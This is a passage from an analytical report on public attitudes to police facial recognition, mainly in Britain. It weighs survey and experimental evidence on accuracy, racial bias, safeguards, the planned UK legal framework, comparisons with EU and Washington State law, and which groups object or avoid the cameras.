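| General acceptance (1 to 5) | 2.94 | 2.49 | 0.43 |
| Acceptance of five specific uses (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 2.49 | 0.24 |
| Belief that it contributes to inequality (1 to 7) | 4.42 | 4.95 | 0.38 |

General acceptance fell by nearly half a point, and acceptance of specific uses fell by about half as much. Part of the difference comes from how the questions were designed. The general score combined support for the technology with how risky, beneficial and worrying people found it, and a message about harm is bound to make the technology seem riskier. Someone can be more worried and still want the police to have it. The specific uses also included some that have nothing to do with the police, such as companies tracking their employees' attendance. Still, the result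 fits Kugler's finding that people support particular uses more firmly than facial recognition in general.

The researcher expected the message to have little effect on some people. People comfortable with inequality, for example, ought to care less that software makes more mistakes with minorities. Before the experiment, participants answered questions measuring whether they preferred some social groups to dominate others, how far they believed in obeying authority, and how much they disliked government interference. The drop in acceptance did not differ detectably with people's scores on any of these three measures. An experiment of this size could have missed moderate differences, but the message clearly did not work only on people already hostile to facial recognition.

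Black people have the most to lose from biased software, but it is harder to tell whether Black participants reacted more strongly. Kugler's first study found no detectable effect of race on comfort, but it measured comfort before anyone had read about errors. The second study had around 126 Black respondents, or about 42 for each description, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

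The two experiments also can't separate the effect of bias from that of inaccuracy. Kugler's negative descriptions mentioned women and minorities as well as general errors, and telling people that software makes more mistakes with minorities also implies that it makes mistakes. To find out whether unfairness matters in itself, a researcher could tell all participants the same overall error rate, then tell half that the errors are spread evenly and half that they fall mainly on one group.

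#### From experiments to real news

The experiments show that beliefs about accuracy affect acceptance, so some of the link between perceived reliability and acceptance in the four-country survey is probably causal. The experiments do not show how long the effect lasts, because both measured opinions within minutes of people reading a one-sided text. In ordinary life, people hear about errors alongside reassurances and news of arrests, and may soon forget all of it.

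Public support did not collapse after the British test results were published in December 2025. In the polls of January and February 2026, clear majorities in England and Wales were still comfortable with watchlist searches and supported the new camera vans. Neither poll repeated a question from an earlier one, so a modest drop could have gone unnoticed. Both polls were also about live use, while the bias was in the retrospective tool, though few people who saw the headlines are likely to have made that distinction. Many others probably never saw the headlines.

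### Is public opinion out of date?

Biometric Update's *Different responses worldwide to facial recognition in criminal justice, report suggests* reports that accuracy was the most important negative factor in the study by Ritchie and colleagues. The researchers argued that facial recognition had become more accurate than the public realized. If so, some of the opposition is based on a mistake and could shrink as people learn more.

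This is partly right, because the best software has improved greatly and Kugler's respondents became more comfortable when they read about the improvement. But the public can also be too optimistic. The Security Industry Association's *U.S. Public Opinion Research on the Support of Facial Recognition* found that 70% of 1,000 American adults in August 2020 believed that facial recognition was accurate for people of all races and ethnicities. The association represents companies that sell the technology, so it had an interest in a favourable result. Even allowing for that, many Americans seem to have overestimated the technology. US government tests had found in 2019 that most algorithms made more errors with Asian and African American faces than with white ones.

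The argument also assumes that the police use current software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the version behind the Police National Database dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated it several times since. Someone in Britain in 2025 whose view of facial recognition came from five-year-old stories about racial bias would have been right about the system that every police force was using, though out of date about the industry. Because nobody had told the data protection regulator about the bias in that system, this person would also have been better informed about it than the regulator.

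So it is hard to say what a correct public understanding would be. Both the good news and the bad news in Kugler's experiment were true. To be up to date, a person would need to know which system the police were using, at what threshold, on what database and for whom. Even specialists could not have known this about the British tool before the government published the test.

Critics of facial recognition say the debate about accuracy misses their main objection. StopWatch treats accuracy as one issue among many in how police use the technology. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that civil liberties groups have called live scanning "intrusive" and "indiscriminate". Both criticisms would apply even to a system that made no mistakes, because it would still check the face of everyone on the street. The police would also still decide who goes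 on the watchlist and where the cameras go.

The 2018 American poll suggests that a minority of the public agrees with the critics. Even when the software was right every time, 16% did not want the police to use it, half as many as when it was right 80% of the time. So accuracy was not the obstacle for roughly half of the opponents. The poll asked only about finding suspects, and some people who accepted that might have objected to scanning crowds. But most people were comfortable with Kugler's city-wide search for a car thief, which suggests that they do not share the critics' view of scanning itself.

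More accurate software may even strengthen the critics' case, because it can follow people more reliably. Kugler's respondents most disliked uses such as identifying people at Alcoholics Anonymous meetings or an opponent's rallies, where correct matches cause most of the harm.

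## Which safeguards do people want, and do the laws provide them?

Safeguards are rules and checks that limit whom the police search for, where they put cameras and how long they keep images. They include a specific law, approval by someone outside the police, human review of matches, training, limits on watchlists and stored images, public notice, published results, and redress for people the police wrongly stop or arrest.

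The ICO survey asked about many of these, in several different ways.

| Safeguard | Share in favour | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
| All UK police forces follow the same rules | 91% | Yes or no |
| An officer reviews each match | 81% | Agree or disagree |
| More than one officer reviews it | 80% | Agree or disagree |
| Police tell people when and where they use live cameras | 70% | Agree or disagree |
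| Police involve the local community before using live cameras | 61% | Choice of several levels |
| Accurate technology | 53% | Pick three priorities |
| Training before officers use it | 35% | Pick three priorities |
| Unbiased technology | 33% | Pick three priorities |
| Rules on sharing facial data with third parties | 29% | Pick three priorities |
| People know when and why police use their data | 22% | Pick three priorities |
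| Rules on how long police store facial data | 19% | Pick three priorities |

Respondents could pick only three safeguards, so the lower figures do not mean that few people want those safeguards. The 35% who picked training put it near the top of their list, and most of the others would presumably want it too.

### What people say would reassure them

People can want a safeguard even if it doesn't affect their support. For example, someone may want signs beside a camera van but still support the van without them. The ICO survey's questions on operator-initiated checks come closest to testing whether safeguards win support. Discomfort was slightly higher after a description of the protections, including a promise not to save the image, but an explanation of the legal limits seemed to reassure about half of the respondents.

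The legal limits look much more effective than the description, but the ICO measured the two differently. It asked people to rate their comfort again after the description, whereas after the legal limits it asked whether their comfort had changed. Someone who was already comfortable could therefore answer "more comfortable" without adding to the number of supporters.

Older people reported more reassurance than the youngest, although more of them had been comfortable to begin with. After reading the limits, between 27% and 32% of people in the age groups over 45 felt "much more comfortable", compared with 16% of those aged 18 to 25. Beforehand, at least 60% of the older groups had been comfortable, compared with 49% of the youngest. Neither result is experimental, because everyone read the same texts in the same order. The description also made the checks more vivid, which could have cancelled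 out any comfort people took from the protections.

Sampson's *UK citizens say the police should be using AI* reports a larger survey, in which CENTRIC, a British security research centre, questioned 10,114 people. Of these, 61.3% supported police use of AI provided that it came with strong accountability, oversight, and technical and legal safeguards. The question included these conditions, so the figure does not measure support without them.

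Other polls do not help much in measuring the effect of safeguards, because the surveys asked different people about different things. In the Home Office survey, 64% of people supported police facial recognition with no conditions attached, which would suggest that safeguards do not increase support. In the Police Foundation's June 2026 poll, only 33% of Londoners supported police use of AI "generally", which would suggest that safeguards nearly double support. To measure their effect, a pollster would have to mention the safeguards to a random half of the respondents. The experiments by Kugler and by Schiff and colleagues randomised information about accuracy, the agency and its purposes, but not about safeguards.

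CENTRIC also found that three-quarters of respondents wanted mandatory accountability processes before the police use AI, and that fewer than 20% thought there was already enough accountability. CENTRIC has developed an accountability framework and software for police forces. Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner who works there, is also a director of Facewatch, which sells facial recognition to shops. CENTRIC's interest in accountability products is a reason to check how the questions were worded, but the finding that people want conditions isn't new. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* (2019) concluded that support for police use depended on limits and safeguards. Five years later the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found that people supported police use of biometrics if it was regulated, according to Biometric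 Update's *Brits support police use of biometrics technology but only if its regulated*.

### A specific law

Britain has no law written for police facial recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, within limits set by data protection, human rights and equality law. The Home Office describes the existing requirements as a "vast patchwork". The campaign group Big Brother Watch complains in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology has spread through police forces and private companies without specific legislation.

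Much of the public seems not to know this. In the ICO survey, 48% agreed that rules and regulations already controlled police use to "a necessary or appropriate level" and 38% were neutral, leaving about 14% who disagreed. People in the ICO's focus groups often assumed that there were rules but could not describe them, and one participant in Northern Ireland supposed that data protection law covered it. *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, from King's College London, summarises a June 2025 survey of more than 2,000 adults that also found significant gaps in awareness of how little regulation there is. King's ran the survey with Liberty, a civil liberties organisation that campaigns for tighter rules, but the ICO does not campaign for them and found similar confusion.

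A new law may not win people over, because those who believe the rules are already adequate have little reason to become more supportive when Parliament passes it. The law may matter more for keeping existing support, since people who discover that there was no specific law could feel misled. The King's survey asked supporters what might make them reconsider and opponents what might make them more accepting, but people do not always know what would change their minds. A better test would be to tell a random half of respondents that no specific law exists and see whether they are less supportive than the other half.

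The ICO's 48% is hard to reconcile with CENTRIC's finding that fewer than 20% thought there was enough accountability. CENTRIC asked about police AI as a whole, which includes tools that people know even less about. The ICO also asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and people with no firm view tend to agree. True satisfaction with the rules on facial recognition may therefore be below 48%.

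People were less complacent about consistency. While 91% thought all UK forces should follow the same rules, only 42% thought they already did, so at least 49% wanted common rules but did not believe they existed. They are right, because the ICO audited five forces and found that they complied inconsistently with data protection law and still needed "significant improvements", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Forces complied better when using live cameras than when running retrospective searches, which worry the public much less.

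### Approval from outside the police

Independent authorisation means that a judge or another outsider must approve a search before the police carry it out, as with a warrant to search a house. The main argument for it is that officers who want to find a suspect are poorly placed to judge whether the search is worth the intrusion on everybody else. The main objection is delay, since officers in a van looking for a kidnapper cannot wait long for a hearing.

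There is little polling on whether people want a judge to decide when the police can use live cameras. The ICO asked instead how far the police should involve the local community before using them. The most common single answer, from 32%, was that the police should need no approval or input, but a combined 61% chose one of several kinds of involvement. These figures don't show how many people would want a judge to decide, because a judge would assess whether the search is lawful and necessary, rather than whether local people object.

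Several participants in the Police Foundation's three focus groups (36 people, London, June 2026) liked the idea of an independent body that could review deployments, purchases of technology and their effects. Such a body could do most of its work after deployments and purchases had happened, so these comments are not evidence that participants wanted prior approval either.

There is also no evidence on how prior approval would affect support. It might raise support for operator-initiated checks, where people worried about giving one officer so much discretion. But a second officer might reassure them just as well and cost less.

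### Human review and training

The safeguard the London groups agreed on most was review by a person. Even participants who were enthusiastic about surveillance technology wanted an identifiable person to answer for each decision. The Police Foundation reports that support "fell sharply" when people imagined software replacing human scrutiny. This is a moderator's impression, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the CENTRIC survey, in which support was lowest for automating core functions such as answering emergency calls.

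Promising human review is unlikely to raise the poll figures, because the questions already include it. For example, 59% found the Home Office's live camera scenario always or usually acceptable, and that scenario included a human check. Removing the check might lower that figure a good deal, but the Home Office did not ask about a system without one.

Agreeing that an officer should review each match also doesn't settle how careful the review will be. In the ICO's focus group of people with criminal records, one participant doubted that an officer would ever overrule the software, and expected the police to arrest the person "to be sure", who would then lose eight hours. The police inspectors' findings about inadequate checks partly support this concern.

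The public ranked training second among its priorities in the ICO survey, and the gaps that the inspectors found in investigators' knowledge suggest it is needed. But in the American experiment by Schiff and colleagues, agencies that admitted to lacking expertise lost almost no support. Although that experiment did not involve facial recognition, it is the only randomised evidence here that is relevant to any of these safeguards.

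### Watchlists and stored images

Rules about who goes on a watchlist strongly affect how intrusive live facial recognition is. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, in part because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to list and where to deploy the cameras. Liberty's journalists have since reported that police watchlists included hundreds of children, some as young as 12.

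King's and Liberty asked the public which groups belong on a watchlist. For retrospective searches, the ICO asked which collections of images the police should be able to compare with footage. Most people were comfortable with the use of custody photographs (76%), international police databases (74%) and immigration records (72%). Most people therefore do not insist that the police search only for those they have previously arrested. Pictures from social media were the least accepted, with 24% uncomfortable. One participant in London called their use too intrusive on "my personal life".

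These answers may partly reflect resignation. Many people in the ICO's focus groups assumed that the police were already searching passport photographs, and some of them disliked this. In one of the Police Foundation's groups, participants had not fully understood that live cameras compare faces only with a watchlist. The Foundation was unsure whether these participants would support searches of wider collections, such as driving licence photographs.

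People are even more confused about stored images. In the ICO survey, 56% of respondents chose at least one issue about the use or storage of personal data among their three priorities. People in its focus groups worried most that the cameras would keep pictures of innocent passers-by, a worry the ICO attributes to a misunderstanding. The Metropolitan Police's system deletes images that match nobody. Explaining this might reassure people if they believed it. A Scottish participant knew that the law requires the police to delete data about people found not guilty, but said, "I personally don't believe that happens."

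The inspectors' findings, reported in Bot Mutiny, support that participant's point. Forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, which the inspectors regarded as a risk to public confidence. Someone who was arrested but never convicted can therefore remain in the database police use for retrospective searches. So the public worries most about the images that the police do delete, and less about a store of images where the police have broken the rules.

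Nearly 40% of CENTRIC's respondents were unwilling to contribute their personal data to train police AI, and only 9.3% were very willing.

### Notice, published results and redress

British police already give public notice of live cameras. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* promises visible signs at each location and posts on social media. Among people in the ICO survey who wanted notice, 65% chose signs and 47% wanted the cameras to be easy to see.

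Support for notice was fairly weak when it conflicted with effectiveness. The ICO pointed out that people who knew about the cameras could cover their faces or avoid the area, then asked whether transparency or effectiveness mattered more. Sixty-one percent chose effectiveness. Since 70% had agreed that the police should announce when and where they use live cameras, at least 31% must have wanted notice but put effectiveness first. They want to know about the cameras as long as knowing does not help suspects escape. Among people aged 56 and over, 39% rejected notice, compared with about 20% of younger people.

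The trade-off question probably exaggerates this readiness to give up notice, because it included a reason for secrecy but none for openness, for example that people cannot complain about a search they never knew of. Similarly, focus group participants first wanted to be told, then changed their minds as they thought about suspects avoiding the area.

Even when people are told that the police are watching, they need published results to judge whether the surveillance was worthwhile. Participants in the Police Foundation's groups wanted regular reports that included local examples and the numbers of deployments and matches. One group did not trust statistics alone and asked for accounts of real cases.

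The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, South London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier. It does not accompany these figures with the number of false alerts, the number of faces scanned, or the change in crime in similar places without cameras. Readers would need all three to judge the cameras' value. Publishing them could reduce support if the results were poor. Transparency would still be worth having, but it would be a mistake to promise ministers that it will make the technology more popular.

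There is less evidence about redress than about the other safeguards. Many people in the CENTRIC survey worried that the police would blame the technology when something went wrong. Some of the Police Foundation's participants wanted a right to see the data held about them, and one ICO participant thought there was no legal recourse when the police broke the rules. That is not strictly true, since the Court of Appeal case began with a complaint by one man from Cardiff. But few people can take a police force to court, and it is not obvious where else they can seek redress. The data protection regulator, the biometrics commissioner, the police inspectorate, the equality commission and the police complaints body each oversee part of the field, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

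### Britain's planned law

The Home Office consulted on a new legal framework from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the department received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion. The department also ran a public dialogue with under-represented groups.

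The government answered on 4 November 2026. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), it undertakes to create specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies that use facial recognition, and a single independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards. The accompanying announcement adds several details:

- Forces may use facial recognition only when it is proportionate and based on intelligence, meaning that officers believe wanted people could be in the area.
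- Someone independent must test the technology for bias by age, gender and race.
- A statutory code of practice will set standards for every force, and a separate code will cover shops and other businesses.
- In extreme cases, the watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

The Home Office concludes that its consultation and other engagement showed public support for a specific law, and says the consultation highlighted "strong support" for the technology. But the consultation's 1,849 responses were self-selected, so they cannot show what the public thinks, as the Home Office recognises. Its representative survey cannot show support for a new law either, since none of the published questions were about one. The CENTRIC and ICO surveys are better evidence that people want firm rules, although neither covered the Home Office's plan.

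Several of the promises match popular safeguards, but they leave the police a lot of discretion. The rule about intelligence limits where cameras go more than whom the police look for. With thousands of names on a watchlist, officers could reasonably believe that a wanted person might pass through almost any busy high street. TechRadar reports that the policing minister, Sarah Jones, told the BBC she would not expect the technology to be used over an unpaid parking fine. Most people would agree, but her expectation restricts the police less than a list of offences in the Act would. Passing a bias test also gives little protection if forces can later lower the match threshold.

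The plan could only partly provide the most popular safeguard, the same rules for all UK police forces. The law would apply in England and Wales, but Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own policing arrangements. The law could still reduce differences among the 43 forces in England and Wales.

#### The commissioner's reservations

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, currently oversees police use of these technologies, and the new body would take over this work. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomes the plan but lists questions it leaves open, including how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable, how businesses will be made to comply, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise.

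Webster also asks which safeguards will be in the Act and which in the code of practice. This matters because a government can usually revise a code with much less scrutiny than an Act. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, argues for a layered approach, with the general rules and key safeguards in primary legislation and the details in secondary instruments that can keep up with the technology. Secondary instruments are sensible for technical standards, but they would be a poor place for the rules on who goes on a watchlist and who approves a search, because a future government would be most tempted to loosen those.

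Money may matter as much as legal powers. Britain left the biometrics commissioner's post vacant for almost a year before Webster took over in November 2025, and the surveillance camera role had been empty for longer. Oversight cannot reassure people who find out that nobody is in charge of it. Parliament will be able to examine the government's plans, which are intended for a Police Reform Bill. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee also opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November 2026, described in the committee's *New inquiry* (2026).

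#### The objections of civil liberties groups

Civil liberties groups agree with the government that Britain needs a law, but disagree about whether the camera rollout should wait for it. Liberty welcomed the commitment but said safeguards should have been in place before the cameras reached town centres. It wants the government to stop the rollout until they are in place, and says the public wants this too.

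The polls only partly support Liberty's last claim. Three-quarters of CENTRIC's respondents wanted accountability in place before the police use AI, which is close to what Liberty proposes. But in the Ipsos poll of February 2026, 64% supported the plan for 40 new camera vans, and that plan did not depend on a law being passed first. Many people probably like both ideas and have never had to choose between them. A poll could test this by asking whether people would prefer the vans now or after legislation.

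Other groups want facial recognition used more narrowly, however well it is supervised. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, told the Home Office that the law should prohibit the technology "in most cases" and otherwise allow it only in very specific circumstances. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups sent the ministry a joint letter in June 2026 listing the minimum protections they considered necessary. Parliament could satisfy much of Liberty's case by adding independent authorisation and a stronger watchdog to the bill, but those changes would not satisfy Statewatch, because the government wants to let the police use live cameras more widely and with more confidence.

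### The European Union and Washington State

The European Union starts from a ban. Its AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, which covers live facial recognition. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It has three exceptions, each only where the use is strictly necessary:

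- a targeted search for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must pass a national law before its police can use these exceptions. The police then need approval for each use from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case they can start before getting approval, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the data. Liberty wants Britain to copy this procedure, which answers most of the objection that approval causes delay.

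The ban does not cover retrospective searches, for which the Act has separate, looser rules. This matches public opinion in Britain, where retrospective searches are the most widely accepted use. But the list of crimes leaves out ordinary theft and antisocial behaviour, even though most people in the Home Office survey accepted live cameras for minor offences as well as serious ones. Under the European rules, few British vans could operate as they do now, because their watchlists include people wanted for a much wider range of offences.

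In the United States, the rules vary by state and city. Washington State has had one of the more detailed laws since July 2021. An agency that wants to use facial recognition must publish a report on how it will use it, invite comments and hold community meetings. It must train its staff, and a person must review any decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Police need a warrant to identify people in real time or track them persistently, except in an emergency or where a court has ordered a search for a missing person. They cannot make an arrest or carry out a search based on a match alone, and prosecutors must tell defendants that the police used the technology.

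This last duty is a form of redress that the British surveys barely covered. A defendant who knows about the search can question whether the match was reliable, and a court can exclude weak evidence. But the duty helps only people who are charged, not someone whom officers stop in the street because of a false alert and then release.

Both laws require the police to get approval from a judge or another outsider for a live search, but the Home Office's announcement contains no such requirement. British opinion polls show large majorities for human review and common rules, but provide little evidence about who people think should have the power to refuse a search. The polls would support allowing searches for a wider range of crimes than the European law does. A legislature might still choose the stricter rule to protect people the police stop by mistake, who are too few to affect a national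 poll.

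## Who objects when most people agree?

In the Home Office survey of England and Wales, 11% of people opposed police use of facial recognition. Men, people aged 16 to 34, Black people, graduates and LGB+ people (lesbian, gay, bisexual or another minority sexuality) were more likely than others to oppose it. People aged 55 and over, white people and heterosexual people were more likely to support it.

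These differences are statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain them, but they may still be small. The Home Office also compared many groups on many questions, so a few of the differences may be flukes. The age difference is almost certainly real, because under-35s found live cameras less acceptable than other people did in all 13 places on the list, from airports to residential streets.

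The groups most likely to object may still make up a small share of objectors. Black people make up about 4% of the population of England and Wales, so even if they were twice as likely as average to object, they would account for only about 8% of opponents. A list of opponents' most common reasons would mainly reflect what white people think. The Home Office held a public dialogue with under-represented groups to reach people who might not respond to a consultation. It reports "differing views" on the form of the new law, but it combines the dialogue with all the other responses, so readers cannot tell whether these groups wanted stricter limits than everyone else.

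### Age, sex and education

The age gap is moderate where figures are available for both older and younger people. In the ICO survey, people over 45 were at least 11 points more likely than those aged 18 to 25 to be comfortable with operator-initiated checks. Older adults were also more accepting of police use in a 2019 Pew survey in the United States. Age made very little difference in the four-country survey, but respondents there were judging facial recognition in general, which includes the face unlock young people use on their phones. Young people may therefore be more wary of police use than of the technology itself.

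None of these surveys can show whether today's young objectors will become more accepting as they age or keep their views. If they keep their views, support will slowly fall as younger generations replace older ones.

Sex differences are less consistent. In the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's poll, women were ten points more favourable than men to police use, and Bromberg and colleagues found in 2020 that American women were especially likely to approve of facial recognition in police body-worn cameras. In the four-country survey, however, men were more accepting of facial recognition in general. In the Home Office survey, men were more likely to oppose police use overall, but also more likely to find operator-initiated checks always or usually acceptable. A larger share of women had never heard of police using the technology, so part of the difference may be that more men had made up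 their minds.

Graduates objected most to cameras in everyday places and at protests. LGB+ respondents were less likely than others to accept them at riots and protests. In its equalities assessment, the Home Office identified no way that facial recognition might indirectly discriminate by sexual orientation, so software errors are unlikely to explain LGB+ respondents' opposition.

### Race in the United States

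Results on race differ across American studies. In Pew's 2019 survey, white people were more accepting of police use than others were, but Kugler found no detectable effect of race on comfort with 15 government uses. Even where there is a gap, most people in each group may agree, as they did when Pew asked about monitoring protests.

Opinion in Detroit, where about three-quarters of residents are Black, is much more guarded. *Detroiters cautious about government use of AI, U-M survey finds* (2026), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, describes a representative survey of more than 2,100 residents conducted between August and October 2025. In the survey, 57% supported the city using AI to identify missing children, but support was 38% for monitoring the upkeep of neighbourhoods, 34% for helping residents find government services and 30% for managing the water system.

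Residents most often opposed using AI to identify crime suspects (39%). Some 55% agreed that this use could harm some people even if it helped others, so at least 16% thought it could cause harm but did not oppose it. Even for finding missing children, 41% thought AI could harm some residents. Asked about AI as a whole, 41% were neutral or unsure whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Residents were much more decided about their personal data, with 64% unwilling to let the city use it to make a new tool more accurate and 22% willing.

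Opposition in Detroit was 39%, far above the 11% in England and Wales, but race is only one possible reason. The Detroit question was about AI and did not specify facial recognition, and the published results do not compare the city's Black and white residents. Another possible reason is Detroit's history with facial recognition. In January 2020 its police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false match, the first such case to become widely known in the United States.

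### Why race can matter and then disappear

In the four-country survey, belonging to an ethnic minority had no detectable effect on acceptance in any country. This result isn't directly comparable with the Home Office's finding about Black people. The Home Office compared Black people with others without adjusting for any differences in age, politics or trust in the police, whereas the regression by Kostka and colleagues compared minority and majority respondents who were alike on every other variable in the model.

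A racial gap in support can disappear when a regression controls for trust in the police. In the Home Office survey, about 73% of people who trusted the police completely or somewhat supported facial recognition, compared with about 42% of those with little or no trust. Suppose 70% of white people and 50% of Black people trusted the police (both figures are invented), and nothing else affected support. Support would then be about six percentage points lower among Black people. But Black and white people with the same level of trust would be equally supportive, so a regression that included trust would show no effect of race.

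*Who Trusts the Algorithm?*, a 2026 conference paper based on an online survey of 952 people, reports a similar pattern. In a simple comparison, respondents from racial and ethnic minorities were less supportive of facial recognition and of predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers controlled for political orientation and other factors. The differences may have shrunk without disappearing, since a non-significant result does not mean there is no difference.

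The choice of controls matters even more in the four-country study, because its regression included whether respondents expected facial recognition to increase discrimination. If people from minorities object because they expect discrimination, comparing people with the same expectation removes the difference between minorities and everyone else. The researchers also asked about facial recognition in general, where discrimination by the police is less relevant. Their result therefore doesn't show that minorities accept police use as readily as everyone else, or that race is irrelevant. Being Black may affect how the police treat people, and so how much they trust the police.

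### Authority and liberty

In *Who Trusts the Algorithm?*, political orientation was the strongest predictor of support. Conservatives supported all 13 police technologies in the survey more than other respondents did. However, "conservative" covers both people who want a strong state to keep order and people who want the state to leave them alone.

The researcher who ran the MTurk experiment on racial bias had earlier measured these outlooks separately in two American surveys. The surveys covered 891 people in October 2019 and another 587 in November 2020, recruited in much the same way as the experiment's participants. One set of questions measured right-wing authoritarianism, a combination of obedience to established authority, support for harsh punishment and attachment to traditional morals. Another measured libertarianism by asking, for example, whether people agreed that the government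 interferes too much in everyday life.

| Correlation with acceptance | 2019 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Libertarianism | −0.13 | −0.24 |

More authoritarian people were more accepting of facial recognition, and more libertarian people were less accepting. Both links remained after the researcher controlled for demographics, scientific knowledge and trust in science, but they were modest. Based on the squared correlations, neither outlook accounted for more than about 7% of the variation in acceptance. The researcher also expected more acceptance among people who prefer some social groups to dominate others, but found no consistent link.

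These results help explain why opposition to facial recognition is not confined to one side of politics. A libertarian may object to the state identifying people at all, while a left-wing critic may object mainly to unequal treatment, so a rule that satisfies one may not satisfy the other. It is uncertain how well this describes Britain, because the participants were all American and the Home Office has not published its results by political outlook.

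### Knowledge, errors and experience

Some people may object because they know more. In the Home Office survey, five groups were more likely to oppose police use, and four of them (men, Black people, LGB+ people and graduates) were also more likely to have heard a lot or a fair amount about it. In the two MTurk surveys, people who did better on a science quiz were less accepting. But over-55s in the Home Office survey were better informed than average and more supportive, so knowledge does not always lead to objections. People may also read more about police surveillance because they already dislike it.

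Other kinds of familiarity seem to raise support. In *Who Trusts the Algorithm?*, people who used AI more often were more supportive of police AI. Mesch and Lam found in *Public perceptions about the police's use of facial recognition technologies* that familiarity helped explain both positive and negative expectations. People who use a chatbot every day learn that AI can be useful without learning how the police choose a watchlist.

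Higher error rates give Black people a reason to object. StopWatch cites a Metropolitan Police report in which eight of ten false alerts from live cameras involved people the force recorded as Black. Ten alerts are too few to establish an error rate, and the result also depends on who walks past the cameras, but the figure would understandably worry Black Londoners.

Errors probably explain only part of the gap. The Home Office surveyed people almost a year before it published test results showing bias in the national police database tool, so respondents cannot have been reacting to those results, although they may have known of earlier findings. The tool makes many more mistakes with Asian faces than with white ones, yet the Home Office did not find Asian people more likely to oppose police use overall. They were more likely to call retrospective searches and live searches for suspects "never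 acceptable", but also more likely never to have heard of police facial recognition. In the ICO survey, 49% of respondents thought the technology might work less well for some groups, but only 18% were uncomfortable with police use, so most people who suspected bias were not uncomfortable.

The replacement software will offer a better test of whether errors are the main cause of the racial gap. If they are, the gap should narrow once people learn that the police have switched and believe the new software treats everyone alike.

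Experience of policing probably explains more, because it would give people a reason to object even to accurate software. A correct match still leads to an encounter with an officer, and someone who expects officers to treat them badly has more to fear from it. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee passes on allegations from Liberty that police wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after facial recognition misidentified them. One of the alleged arrests took place after the laboratory's report on the bias. The Home Office recognises that officers might treat people differently for covering their head or face for religious or health reasons, although it has no evidence that this happens.

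The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The ICO survey did not record how officers had treated people, and the Home Office survey included too few Black respondents to compare them reliably by experience. A better survey would include many more Black people and cover their own and their families' encounters with the police.

### Staying away from the cameras

People who object to a police facial recognition van can do little about it except avoid it. The Home Office asked people what they would do if they knew the police were using live facial recognition in a particular public area. 67% said it would not affect whether they went there, and 8% said they would be more willing to go. Another 17% said they would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there, and 4% said they would avoid it completely. Under-35s, men, graduates and LGB+ people were more likely to consider avoiding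 the area or spending less time there. People from ethnic minorities were more likely both to consider avoiding the area and to say they would avoid it completely.

*Further Reading* (2025), a press report reposted by an anonymous blogger, gives Home Office figures for the gap. Among ethnic minority respondents, 11% would avoid the area completely, compared with 3% of white respondents. The figure for Black respondents was 9%. A repost is a weak source, but the numbers are consistent with the official total. Ethnic minorities make up about 18% of the population, so the overall average would be about 4%. On these figures, people from ethnic minorities would make up more than two-fifths of those who would avoid the area completely.

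A chilling effect occurs when people give up a lawful activity for fear of being watched, or of what might follow. The Home Office accepts that facial recognition could interfere with freedom of expression, assembly and association. The harm is small if someone shops on another street, but greater if they stay away from a protest or a place of worship, because they give up the exercise of a basic right. The harm can also fall on a particular community. Police used facial recognition at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Caribbean culture in London, where according to the Home Office they stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven people. Those figures would not show whether the cameras also kept some Black Londoners at home.

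Survey answers may be a poor guide to what people do. Taken at face value, the 4% represents about two million people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, but many of them would probably not take a detour to avoid a camera van if they were late for work, and others would never notice the signs. Some who did stay away might be people the police were looking for, and their avoidance would not be a chilling effect in the usual sense.

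The survey could also have missed real effects, because it asked only about entering an area. A person might visit a town centre as usual but decide not to join a demonstration there, or join it and leave early. Others might stop going out with a friend who is on a watchlist.

Police could measure some of this by sending out the vans on randomly chosen days, announcing each deployment in advance, and counting passers-by on days with and without cameras. If fewer people came on camera days, the announcements or the cameras would be the likely cause. The counts would not show who had stayed away, so researchers would also need to interview people in the groups most likely to avoid the cameras, including those who had not come.

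## When does support turn into opposition?

A minority of people in Britain oppose police facial recognition, but majority support for surveillance can disappear quickly. In 2025 most Americans supported roadside cameras that record number plates, but by August 2026 more opposed them than supported them.

Support could turn into opposition if the authorities use a system for new purposes, if officers misuse it, if it makes visible errors, or if people come to feel that nobody controls it. These tend to happen together in real controversies, but researchers can change one at a time in an experiment.

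### Efficiency and the sense of control

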